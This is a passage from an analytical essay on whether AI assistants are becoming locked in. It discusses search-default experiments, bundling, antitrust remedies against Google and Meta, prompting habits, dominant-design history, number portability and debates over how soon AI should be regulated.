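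If agents had a standard way to prove whom they act for and what they may do, services could judge them all by the same rules. That standard would probably be harder to replace than a request format. Software can safely convert a request from one format to another, but a service such as an airline or bank can't rely on converted proof of an agent's authority unless it already trusts whoever runs the software.

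## Defaults, bundling and habit

People can also stay with an assistant that stores nothing about them because it came with their phone, appears beside the email they are answering, or was the first one they opened. Web search has long worked like this. Google has about 90% of the world market, although switching to another search engine takes only a minute or two.

People may stay with Google because it is better, because changing the setting is too much trouble, because they never think about it, or because they wrongly believe the alternatives are bad. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses a field experiment to separate these explanations, which can't be done from market shares.

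### Paying people to try Bing

In spring 2024, 2,354 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on a computer. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google and the rest used Microsoft's Bing. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches near the end |
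|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Two-week trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 22% |
| Two-day change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | About 40% |

When Google users were asked to choose a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing. Asking people to choose removes both the effort of switching and the problem of not thinking about it, so neither had kept many of them from using Bing. The two-week trial gave people experience of Bing, and 33% of those who switched for $10 stayed with it when they chose again without payment. In a later survey of those who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

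Nobody reminded the two-day group to choose, and 46% of those who accepted the $10 were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people in this group why, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default, and that the effort of changing it is negligible for the rest.

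Many people hardly cared which search engine they used. A $1 offer raised Bing's share to 31% during a two-week period, but even $25 raised it only to 74%.

The researchers used these results to simulate several policies. Removing every obstacle, including mistaken beliefs, would raise Bing's share of searches on American computers from 11% to 24%. A screen that asks people to choose a search engine when they first install Google's Chrome browser would add only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would leave consumers worse off by an average of $73 a year because many would stay with a search engine they liked less. The best option was to start everyone on Bing and ask them to choose later, which would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

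The participants were younger and better educated than most Americans, and people who take paid surveys may respond more strongly than most to $10. The experiment also left out phones, where changing a default may be harder.

### How far this applies to assistants

In search, Google has both the best reputation and the most valuable defaults, but among assistants different companies have these advantages. ChatGPT leads in app use, while Google controls Android and Meta controls WhatsApp. OpenAI has no phone operating system of its own. For now, defaults work a bit like the $10 payment, by getting ChatGPT users to try something else. They may have helped Gemini catch up, though nobody has measured by how much. If Gemini pulls ahead, the same defaults will start to protect its lead.

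People also know more about rival assistants than they did about rival search engines. The Google users in the experiment made 98% of their searches on Google, whereas many AI users have tried more than one assistant. But this knowledge goes out of date. The search model assumes that Bing's quality stays the same, so two weeks of using it teaches someone all they need to know. Someone who gave up on an assistant a year ago may be judging it by an AI model that the company has since replaced two or three times.

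Inattention probably matters less for someone's main assistant than for search. A browser sends every search typed into the address bar to the default engine, but someone who prefers ChatGPT can open its app without changing any setting. Defaults should matter more for free users and for quick requests, such as asking about the weather by holding down a button.

The experiment also tested how much quality matters. For some of the people trying Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. They rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only about 3 points, which could have been chance. Subscribers to assistants seem more responsive to quality, since in the card data they switch when a rival releases a better model.

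### Built into mail and phones

Much of the data Gemini can draw on in Gmail, Photos and Search existed long before Gemini did, so a new Gemini user benefits from it on the first day.

Bundling differs from a one-time switching cost because a user who leaves loses its benefit every month. Suppose Gemini saves someone ten seconds on each of 15 requests a day because it already has access to their email and calendar. That adds up to 75 minutes a month, worth $12.50 at $10 an hour. A rival would have to be better by that much every month, whereas a user who spends an hour moving their saved memories only has to do it once. Connectors can shrink the gap by giving other assistants access to the same mail. But Google controls both Gmail and Gemini, so it can decide how well outside assistants work with Gmail.

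Phones are more open to competition because many phone makers don't have a leading assistant of their own. Apple began letting Siri pass questions to ChatGPT in December 2024, and Google began paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones in January 2025.

An American court has since limited such deals. In August 2024 it found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and its 2025 remedies also cover generative AI. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. The remedies also limit payments to partners, according to Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*. Google can't make payment for one app depend on the placement of another, stop a partner from also offering a rival's generative AI product, or require a partner to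 keep Gemini for more than a year to get paid.

The final judgment of 5 December 2025 also bars Google from requiring companies to distribute its generative AI products to get a licence for its app store, Google Play. This applies to devices sold in the United States (Mealey's, *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google*, 2025). The remedies last six years (Winston & Strawn, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, 2025).

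Google can still pay phone makers to include Gemini, as long as the deal isn't exclusive (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The one-year limit on these deals may matter most, because a phone maker can reconsider its default every year without giving up payments from a longer contract. But these rules cover Google's deals with other companies, and Google doesn't need a deal to put Gemini in Gmail or on its own Pixel phones.

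Built In's *AI Saved Google From an Antitrust Breakup. But at What Cost?* reports that the government had also asked for choice screens, but the court didn't order them. The search experiment suggests that they would have changed little. It also casts doubt on the court's order that Google share some of its search data with rivals. Allcott and colleagues estimate from Bing's records that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to only 24.8%, though they call this part of their work speculative. A phone maker that started customers on another assistant and asked them to choose a month later would probably do more for competition than either remedy.

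### Meta and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, which led the Italian Competition Authority to open an investigation that July. In October Meta went further than making its assistant the default, announcing that other companies could no longer offer general-purpose assistants through WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026. Ribera says in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the ban shut out ChatGPT and Perplexity as well as smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

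Competition authorities reacted unusually fast. Italy ordered Meta to suspend the new terms on 24 December 2025, before they had fully taken effect (Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI*, 2025). Brazil's authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January after complaints from the chatbot companies Luzia and Zapia. Meta then began charging rivals for access instead of excluding them. In April, CADE decided that the charges broke its order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied.

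On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. It considered the fee equivalent to a ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, in 2019. Ribera, who oversees EU competition policy, said that without the order the market could have tipped before the investigation was over.

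Meta objects that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free while many European businesses pay for it (Chan, 2026, in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It has also argued that chatbots strain WhatsApp's systems and that rivals don't need WhatsApp. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May.

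Meta has a point about OpenAI. Losing WhatsApp was unlikely to threaten ChatGPT, which has its own hugely popular app. The Commission's case is stronger for a small company that reaches most of its users through WhatsApp. Meta could lift the ban in days, but a startup that had closed in the meantime might never come back. Even an easily reversed policy can therefore have lasting effects, which is a good reason to act before the investigation is finished.

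The order is unlikely to change what most people use. The Italian authority worried that consumers are reluctant to change their habits (Italian Competition Authority, 2025), and giving rivals access doesn't overcome that reluctance by itself. Meta AI is still built into the app, while people have to seek out its rivals. The order's main benefit is that rivals can stay in business long enough for people to try them.

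### How first attempts become habits

People also develop habits in how they word their requests. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 conversations by 7,955 people who used ChatGPT's models through a public research website between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the task in each conversation's first message from the wording around it. In "Could you help me write a cover letter?", the task is writing the letter and the wording is "Could you help me". They then used a language model to measure how similar each person's wording was across conversations.

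People kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped finding new ways to ask. For the 2,032 most regular users, the averages closely followed two formulas, where n is the number of conversations so far and ln is the natural logarithm:

- kinds of task = 0.645 × n + 0.898
- kinds of wording = 1.004 × ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

After five conversations, a person had brought about four kinds of task and used two kinds of wording. After 20, they had brought about 14 kinds of task but used only three or four kinds of wording. Each person mostly kept to their own style, and people didn't converge on a single best one.

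People tended to keep using words from their first five conversations. Those who had said "please" early used it in 29% of their later opening messages, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For each of the 13 words and phrases tested, people who had used it early were about 6 to 49 times as likely as others to use it later. Some repetition would happen with any text, but the same ratio for the letter "b" was only 2.2.

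These ratios don't show that the first attempts caused the later ones, since polite people will say "please" in both their first conversation and their fiftieth. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this by giving each person their own baseline in a statistical model. But whether someone used a word early on is also a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't cleanly separate the effect of early experience from that of lifelong manners. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. A better test would randomly show newcomers different example requests and check whether their wording still differed later.

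The study also found that people who varied their wording more in their first few conversations kept using the service for longer. An increase of 0.1 in average variety, on a scale where 0 means identical wording, was associated with 58% to 77% more days of use. This may be because experimenting helps people get more out of an assistant, or because keen users experiment more.

### Why these habits can move with the user

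Prompting habits may make it easier to switch assistants, because they carry over from one to another. Someone who writes short commands to ChatGPT can write the same commands to Claude. Assistants accept ordinary language, so the user doesn't have to relearn anything basic, as a typist does when changing keyboard layouts.

One result suggests that habits don't carry over completely. When 246 people in the study moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the wording of their prompts changed about as much as a beginner's does. The website looked the same for both models, so the change of model seems to have been enough to make them experiment again. But they had chosen to try GPT-4 and may have been curious people anyway. Nobody in the study moved to another company's assistant, so it can't show directly how habits change in that case.

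If people keep their habits, those habits will help features last across the industry. Suppose a company finds that its assistant works much better when users fill in a short form stating their goal, budget and deadline. Existing users would probably go on typing "can you help me with", and the company would have to make that work well or risk losing them to a rival that did. Every company, even one that has never had a large market share, then has a reason to support the old way of asking. New users would be easier to teach, but many people have already used an assistant.

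Bundling is more likely than defaults to tie people to a particular company, and Google has the most to gain from it because so many people already keep their mail and photos there. Defaults are weaker when a rival's app is easy to open, and contracts with phone makers can change every year. But bundling can also make built-in assistants standard across the industry. Google, Microsoft and Meta all build their own assistants into products people already use, so someone who moves their mail from Google to Microsoft still gets a built-in assistant. Removing an assistant's button is easy now, but removing the assistant will be harder if the companies redesign their mail and messaging apps around having one.

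## How long comparable technologies took to settle, and what undid them

Companies have redesigned products around a new feature many times, so there is some record of how long it takes and how often the result lasts. Business scholars have studied that record since the 1970s. They use the term "dominant design" for the product form that an industry settles on and buyers come to expect, such as the closed steel car with a petrol engine.

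### How an industry settles on a design

William Abernathy and James Utterback introduced the idea of a dominant design in 1978, drawing on the history of the car industry. When a product is new, nobody knows what the technology can do or what buyers want, so companies try many designs. Eventually one company combines features that others introduced separately into a model with broad appeal, and its rivals have to copy that model or leave the market. After that, companies compete less by inventing new designs and more by making the same one cheaply.

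A dominant design isn't necessarily locked in. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the research in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* and found five kinds of explanation for why one design wins. Two of them, economies of scale and network effects, are forms of increasing returns. But a design can also win because it is the best compromise between competing needs, because a company promoted it cleverly, or because companies and governments negotiated. If it is the best compromise, companies may keep it because they would still choose it today.

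The time an industry takes to settle varies widely. In cars, the petrol engine had beaten steam and electricity by 1902, about 16 years after Karl Benz's first car. The modern bicycle layout arrived in 1885, some 20 years after the first pedal bicycles. Aeroplanes took 30 years from the Wright brothers' first flight to converge on one layout. Computing has been faster. Intel's processors became the standard in personal computers in 1983, eight years after the Altair, the first popular model. History of Computer Communications' *Appendix A* describes a contest between two ways of connecting office computers that lasted only from 1982 to 1986.

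Scholars disagree about how often a new design replaces a dominant one. Fernando Suarez and Utterback studied seven products and found that each had only one dominant design, which lasted as long as the product had customers. Anderson and Tushman, who followed the cement, glass and minicomputer industries over periods of up to 92 years, instead found repeated cycles in which a breakthrough led to renewed competition between designs and then to a new standard.

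Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same design. American carmakers made the V-8 engine standard in the 1930s and later moved away from it, but they kept the petrol engine throughout, so whether this counts as a reversal depends on whether the design is defined by engine layout or by fuel. Other designs dominated only for a while. Murmann and Frenken cite research in which aircraft had a dominant design from 1933 to 1942 and motorcycles from 1937 to 1949, after which variety grew again because people were using both for more purposes.

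### Why a dominant design is hard to recognise at the time

Anderson and Tushman count a design as dominant if it holds more than half of new sales for at least four years. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so even if the chat format had most of the market from its first day, it could not pass this test until the end of November 2026. Passing wouldn't prove that the format will last, since the aircraft layout of 1933 would have passed easily and was later replaced.

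Fast growth doesn't reliably show that a technology will last. Data PBXs connected office computers much as a switchboard connects telephones. Their sales rose from $45 million in 1982 to $119 million in 1984, according to History of Computer Communications, but by 1986 data PBXs had lost to local area networks.

Masuda and Haruyama (2024) think it is possible to forecast a dominant design. They sorted Japanese projector patents into product improvements and manufacturing improvements, and took the point where the two trends cross as the sign of a dominant design. But they chose projectors because that market had already matured, so they had good reason to expect a dominant design before they looked for one. A forecast published while a market is still young would be much more convincing.

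### Cases that lasted and cases that didn't

The dates below are approximate, because "settled" is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Launch | Looked settled | What happened next | What held it in place | What broke it, or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in web search | 1998 | Mid-2000s | Still has about 90% of the market | Reputation, defaults, data from searches | Bing and choice screens changed little |
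| Netscape's web browser | 1994 | 1996 | Lost to Internet Explorer by 1999 | An early lead | Microsoft included a free rival with Windows |
| Internet Explorer | 1995 | About 2000 | Chrome passed it in 2012 | The Windows default, and websites built for it | Better browsers, Google's promotion of Chrome |
| MySpace, a social network | 2003 | 2006 | Facebook passed it in 2008–09 | Users' friends were there | People could use both while their friends moved |
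| iPhone and Android | 2007–08 | About 2012 | No reversal | Apps written for the two systems | Windows Phone attracted too few app makers |
| Third-party cookies | 1994 | About 1997 | Safari blocks them, Chrome still accepts them | Advertising income | Google announced their removal in 2020 and gave up in 2024 |
| Five-foot railway gauge in the American South | 1830s | By 1860 | Railways abandoned it in 1886 | Trains had to fit the neighbours' track | The companies agreed to convert together |

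Leading browsers and social networks have lost their leads to competitors that kept most of the same features. Netscape's share fell from over 70% to under 1% within a few years, as Vasquez Duque (2025) recounts in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, and Internet Explorer later lost an even larger lead. Chrome kept the address bar, the back button and bookmarks, just as Facebook kept MySpace's profile pages and lists of friends.

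Winning one market can also protect a lead in another. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) points out that Google has been Chrome's default search engine since the browser's launch, so Internet Explorer's decline strengthened Google's position in search.

MySpace lost its lead within about three years despite having the strongest kind of direct network effect. A social network's usefulness to someone depends on how many of their friends are on it. Facebook spread one college at a time, so a student could find most of their friends there while MySpace was still far larger. Smartphones were different because app makers had to move. They saw little reason to write for Windows Phone while it had few users, and users saw little reason to buy a phone with few apps.

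Third-party cookies, which advertisers rely on for tracking, are a clear example of a feature that became harder to remove over time. In February 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard that required browsers to refuse them unless the user chose otherwise. Netscape and Microsoft, which made nearly all browsers, ignored the standard, though at that point the two companies could have ended the practice by changing a default setting.

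In January 2020, Google announced that Chrome would drop third-party cookies within two years, but it also had to build a replacement that advertisers would accept. Britain's competition authority then intervened because the change might have favoured Google's own advertising business. Google postponed the change several times before abandoning it. Apple began blocking these cookies completely in Safari in 2020 with far less trouble, because it depends much less on advertising.

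An old standard can also disappear quickly once the companies using it agree to change. Over two days in 1886, after months of preparation, railway workers in the American South moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track, replacing a gauge that was about 50 years old. Trade with the North had grown so much that incompatible track cost the railways more than converting it.

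A table like this isn't a sound basis for estimating how often lock-in happens, because historians are much more likely to write about lock-ins that lasted than ones that dissolved. Suppose 100 technologies once looked settled, and only 20 lasted. If historians write about 90% of those 20 but only 10% of the other 80, they will cover 18 lasting cases and 8 dissolved ones. A reader would conclude that about 70% last, when the true figure is 20%.

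It is better to start with product categories and check which of them settled, as Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy did for 63 office products and household goods in *The emergence of dominant designs* (2006). A dominant design was more likely where companies couldn't easily keep the profits from an invention to themselves and where they spent heavily on research. It was less likely where the product was radically new and, surprisingly, where network effects were strong. Strong network effects may make buyers wait longer, because choosing the losing design would hurt them more, or make companies compete harder, because winning is worth more.

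Assistants meet most of the conditions for settling on a dominant design. Companies copy one another's features within months and spend enormous amounts on research, and network effects among users are fairly weak. But assistants are also radically new, which in that study made a dominant design less likely and slower to arrive.

### What happened when rules made switching easier

Governments have often tried to weaken provider lock-in, and telephone number portability is the best-studied attempt. Before it, people who changed mobile operator had to give everyone a new number. Singapore let customers keep their old number from 1997, and many other countries followed.

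Most studies found that prices fell modestly. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, estimate a fall of at least 4.15% across 15 EU countries. For Chile, *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* gives 7.2%. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, find that list prices in the United States fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Heavy users gained the most. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* reports that average prices fell by 6.8% for the American plans with the most minutes, but by only 1% for the smallest plans.

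Customers also moved to better operators. By June 2004, seven months after the American rule took effect, AT&T, which had the worst service quality, had lost about a fifth of its market share, while Verizon, which had the best, had gained slightly. Both had cut prices by nearly the same percentage. Chen and colleagues conclude that many people had put up with poor service to keep their number. That is probably right, but AT&T's customer-service software also failed badly in November 2003, just as the rule began, and must have driven some people away. The price result is also uncertain, because every American market adopted portability at once, leaving none for comparison. In South Korea, prices were already falling by about 7% a year and continued to do so.

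Lyons (2010), in *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, compared 30 countries and found lower prices only where operators had to transfer a number within five days. Even there, the effect took about a year to appear. In Britain, transfers at first took 25 days on average, and only 12% of residential customers who switched kept their number. When the average fell to five days, 18% did, and the share among businesses rose from half to 80%. By this standard, the month that a company has to answer a European data request looks far too long for people switching assistants, while the tools for importing memory are already fast enough.

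Companies can also respond to number portability in ways that regulators didn't intend. Gandelman, Roldán and Viera found in *An Examination of Numerical Portability in Mobile Communication in Uruguay* that operators there moved more customers onto contracts, which created a new obstacle to leaving. In *Out of the Trap*, Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria (2022) studied operators worldwide from 2000 to 2017 and found that portability raised the price of prepaid plans and hardly changed the price of contracts, so operators' profits rose. They explain that operators had been selling prepaid plans cheaply to attract people who would later buy a contract from them. Attracting those people was worth less once they could easily take their number to another company.

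Free assistants work similarly. Suppose one free user in twelve eventually subscribes. If subscribers rarely leave and each brings in $120 of profit, a free user is worth $10 to the company. If they leave more often and each brings in only $48, a free user is worth $4, and the company has less reason to offer a generous free version. A rule that makes switching easier could therefore help subscribers but leave people who never pay with a worse product.

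The portability rule made it easier to leave a provider, but it probably strengthened the lock-in of one feature, the phone number itself. People who can keep a number for life give it to their bank, their doctor and their messaging apps, and every operator has to support it.

Choice screens have a weaker record against market leaders. Vasquez Duque found that the browser screen Microsoft had to show Europeans from 2010 reduced Internet Explorer's share by about 2% at most. After the EU's Digital Markets Act required choice screens in March 2024, Google Search lost less than 1% and Chrome less than 2.5%. Google lost more than 10 percentage points in Russia and Turkey, but both countries changed its contracts with phone makers and had a strong local rival in Yandex, and Turkey didn't use a choice screen.

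The same European screens made a large difference to Firefox, a small rival. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, from 15 months after the rule began, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones and 12% more on Android than it would otherwise have had. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data. Their result is compatible with Vasquez Duque's, because if 1% of iPhone owners used Firefox before, doubling that number would take only about one percentage point from other browsers. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports one Firefox selection every ten seconds, or about 3 million a year.

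The most useful part of the study is the difference between iPhones and Android phones. Apple showed the choice screen to people who already had an iPhone, and later replaced Safari at the bottom of the home screen with the browser they chose. Android mostly showed the choice screen on new phones and usually left Chrome's icon where it was. The Act's rule on choice screens also covers virtual assistants, so similar details could decide whether a smaller assistant benefits.

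### Has the industry settled on chat?

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI industry has converged on chatbots unusually fast and that this is harmful. A search engine lists sources to compare, but a chatbot usually gives one confident answer, which hides the alternatives and is awkward to challenge. People who rely on such answers may lose the habit of working things out. As money and talent go into chatbots, specialised tools become harder to find, so people use chatbots even more.

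They would prefer many separate tools with controls such as sliders, simulations and editable rules, and with ordinary language as an option. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) instead proposes replacing the single persona that answers users with several that deliberate.

Only the part of Ghosh and colleagues' argument about money and talent explains why chat would get harder to reverse, and the evidence for it is thin. Much of the spending they describe goes on data centres, which can run a design tool or an agent as easily as a chatbot. Chatbots could more plausibly take skilled designers and engineers away from other products, but companies can reassign them within months. Ghosh and colleagues also call the chatbot paradigm "neither inevitable nor irreversible". Two of their examples of better alternatives, Anthropic's Claude Design and Google's NotebookLM, come from companies that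 sell leading chatbots.

Whether the industry converged on chat too early depends on how much companies had learned about the alternatives, not on whether chatbots do harm. Other formats came first. From 2020 OpenAI offered developers a system that continued whatever text they typed, and in 2021 GitHub's Copilot was finishing programmers' lines of code. ChatGPT then attracted far more people with a similar kind of model, so chat probably won partly because it was easier to use. But the earlier products were mainly for programmers, and the general public never had a comparable chance to try anything other than chat. That is a fair reason to suspect that the industry settled before it knew enough.

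The format has also kept changing. Most Gemini users now speak to it, and agents can work for hours on a task without another message from the user. Anderson and Tushman found that the original form of a breakthrough never becomes the dominant design. If that holds here, the industry won't settle on the plain text box of 2022.

Voice and agents threaten some parts of the format more than others. Murmann and Frenken suggest that the parts of a product that affect many of its functions are the hardest to change. The text box affects little besides the screen. Turn-taking affects much more, because companies train models on conversations, developers send requests as lists of messages, and memory systems store notes from past chats. Spoken conversation still involves taking turns, so agents are the more serious challenge, although people usually give them instructions and read the results in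 a chat.

Companies may add new formats without removing the old one. In a small example from Masuda and Haruyama's projector data, three large Japanese manufacturers were putting the digital HDMI socket on all their standard office models by 2013, but they kept the older analogue socket on every model too. A text box costs even less to keep, so a better measure of whether chat is losing its place than the presence of a text box would be the share of an assistant's work done without a recent message from a person. If that share passed half and stayed there, conversation would have become one way of giving instructions to a different sort of product.

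### Does fast adoption shorten the wait?

Choices that a few software companies could make by themselves mostly settled within two to eight years. Cars, bicycles, aircraft and railways took 15 to 30 years, because people had to build factories, lay track or learn new skills. On that evidence, the features of AI assistants belong in the faster group.

Fast adoption seems to bring an early leader sooner, as Arthur's model predicts, but it doesn't make the lead last. Netscape and MySpace each took two or three years to look unbeatable and lost their lead within about three more. A free product that people can take up in an afternoon is usually just as easy to drop. Third-party cookies spread at a similar speed but have survived for three decades, because an advertising industry grew up that depended on them.

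The number of users is a poor guide to how soon a feature will settle for good, and the speed at which other businesses build on it is a better one. More than a billion people use the chat box, but few outside companies would lose much if its design changed. Advertising in ChatGPT is less than a year old and already has tens of thousands of advertisers, and developers have written far more software around the message formats than around the chat box.

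## How far to trust claims of a short window

People who say that time is running out to shape AI usually point to how fast it is spreading. Speed alone is weak evidence, but there may be other good reasons to act early. The best-known argument about timing is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British researcher who wrote about the control of technology, described in 1980. People still cite it in debates about when to regulate something new.

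### Collingridge's dilemma

When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". ChatGPT's memory is an example. In 2024 it was a short list of saved facts, and OpenAI could have redesigned it without upsetting many people. But nobody could study how years of stored memories affect users, because no user had accumulated them yet.

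Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about new technology, so he concluded that they should favour technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, rather than simply act early. Genus and Stirling explain this in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), and complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. Judging how easily a mistake can be corrected takes less foresight than predicting harm. An engineer may have no idea whether a design will turn out badly, but can often say what it would take to replace it.

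Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistake the "control cost", which is close to what reversal cost means here. For cases where nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that people lose less if they have to abandon them. He also wanted several technologies to stay in use, so that no single one became indispensable. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

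Most features of an assistant show none of these signs. A company can rewrite a persona in days without special equipment. The data centres that run the assistant show all four signs, and they could make some features harder to change. Collingridge described how energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra power, which seemed to confirm the forecast. He called this a hedging circle. OpenAI could end up in a similar circle, since it has ordered computing based on revenue forecasts and now needs people to use its products enough, and see enough ads, to pay for it.

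Genus and Stirling think Collingridge left important gaps. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but didn't explain how to identify them or give them real influence over powerful companies. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may need large changes quickly. For assistants, the gap about power matters most. OpenAI could switch off advertising in a week, but the technical ease of correcting that decision doesn't help if OpenAI doesn't want to correct it.

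### Late control often works

The law professor Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Parson examines knowledge of a risk and control over it separately, and finds that the two don't always move in opposite directions.

Late control worked for air pollution from cars. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up. Engines kept changing, but the pollutants were familiar, so regulators knew what to measure and limit. Nuclear power is a more surprising success, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma at its worst. Nobody could calculate the risk of a rare accident well. But there were only a few plants, competent organisations ran most of them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Engineers could therefore build in several layers of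 protection without knowing exactly which they would need.

In the 1970s, biologists paused the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then went ahead under stricter laboratory rules. Public agencies paid for much of the research, which gave them a strong means of control. Parson admits that some of these successes might partly be luck. A few decades without a catastrophe can't show that the risk of a very unlikely one is under control.

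Governments have been slower to control products that caused harm in a way scientists had not yet discovered. Los Angeles had plenty of cars before a chemist worked out in the 1950s how their exhaust produced smog. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, seemed harmless until 1974, when two chemists showed that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments eventually controlled both car exhaust and CFCs.

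Assistants resemble two other kinds of case that Parson considers hard. In the first, which includes smartphones and social media, the harm depends on how people respond to the product, and nobody can fully observe that until people are using it. In the second, the technology is so loosely defined that a law can easily cover the wrong things. Parson's examples include AI and cloning. Researchers found ways around clumsy bans on cloning.

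The loose definition is also a problem for claims of a short window. "AI" covers an assistant's memory, its advertising, the interface developers use and much else, and each could become harder to change for a different reason and at a different speed. A claim that the window for AI is closing may therefore be true of some of these features and false of others.

Parson recommends controlling some high-stakes technologies early, even under deep uncertainty, but with rules that authorities can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. That would mean giving more power to technical experts, which Parson acknowledges is a drawback for democracy. Collingridge would probably have been uneasy about giving them that power, because he thought experts tended to serve the large organisations that paid for their advice.

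### Four warnings and a reply

Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made one of the most widely read claims of a short window in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the New York Times on 24 March 2023. Harari is a historian, and Harris and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology. The three argued that society should deal with AI before politics, the economy and daily life come to depend on it, and that if people wait for chaos, "it will be too late to remedy it". Their evidence was social media, whose harms they said had gone uncorrected because too many institutions had become entangled with it.

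Harris and Raskin were more specific in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk from the same month. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, they predicted a "race to intimacy" that would be won by the chatbot with the closest relationship to its user. They asked companies to slow the public release of these models, but not the research.

*Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also compares AI with social media but makes a narrower claim about teenagers and friendly personas. It says that lawmakers were late in protecting young people from social media but "have the chance to act far earlier" with AI.

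Harris's later warnings are about political power. In February 2026, Fortune quoted him as saying, "This is the last moment that human political power will matter." He expects AI to take over so much work that governments will depend less on their people for tax revenue, and so have less reason to listen to them. Two months later, he told the podcaster Sam Harris in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026) that society was very far along this path but that "it's not too late", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

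The Brussels think tank Bruegel took the opposite view in *The age of competition in generative artificial intelligence has begun*, written early in the ChatGPT boom. It argued that competition was working and that intervention by competition authorities would "at best, be premature". It wanted them to watch the market and act only against misuse of market power or excessive concentration through acquisitions.

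| Claim | What would become hard to change | Why | Deadline for acting | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harari and colleagues, March 2023 | AI in general | Society comes to depend on it | Before that dependence | Governments correct serious harms after AI is in wide use |
| Harris and Raskin's talk, March 2023 | Intimate chatbots | Companies compete for closeness, then society adapts to the result | Before AI is built into everything | Companies make chatbots less intimate and keep their users |
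| NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, October 2025 | Friendly personas for teenagers | Friendliness brings in revenue | None | Late rules protect teenagers as cheaply as early ones |
| Harris, early 2026 | People's power over governments | Governments stop needing workers | "The last moment" is now | Voters still win laws that AI companies oppose after AI has taken over much of the work |
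| Bruegel (the opposite view) | Nothing yet | Companies compete effectively | None | One company becomes dominant before authorities can respond |

None of these sources estimates how much harder a change would be later. "Too late" could mean that a change would take twice as much effort, or that it would be impossible, and these call for very different responses. Only Harris and Raskin's talk and the NYU Stern article name a feature of assistants that a company could change.

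### How the claims have held up

Few of the claims include a date, and the dates in the clearest ones haven't passed yet. Harari and colleagues wrote that by 2028 the American presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". A November 2025 interview with Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post, was titled *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes*. Two years from then is late 2027, although the programme's makers, rather than Harris, may have chosen the title.

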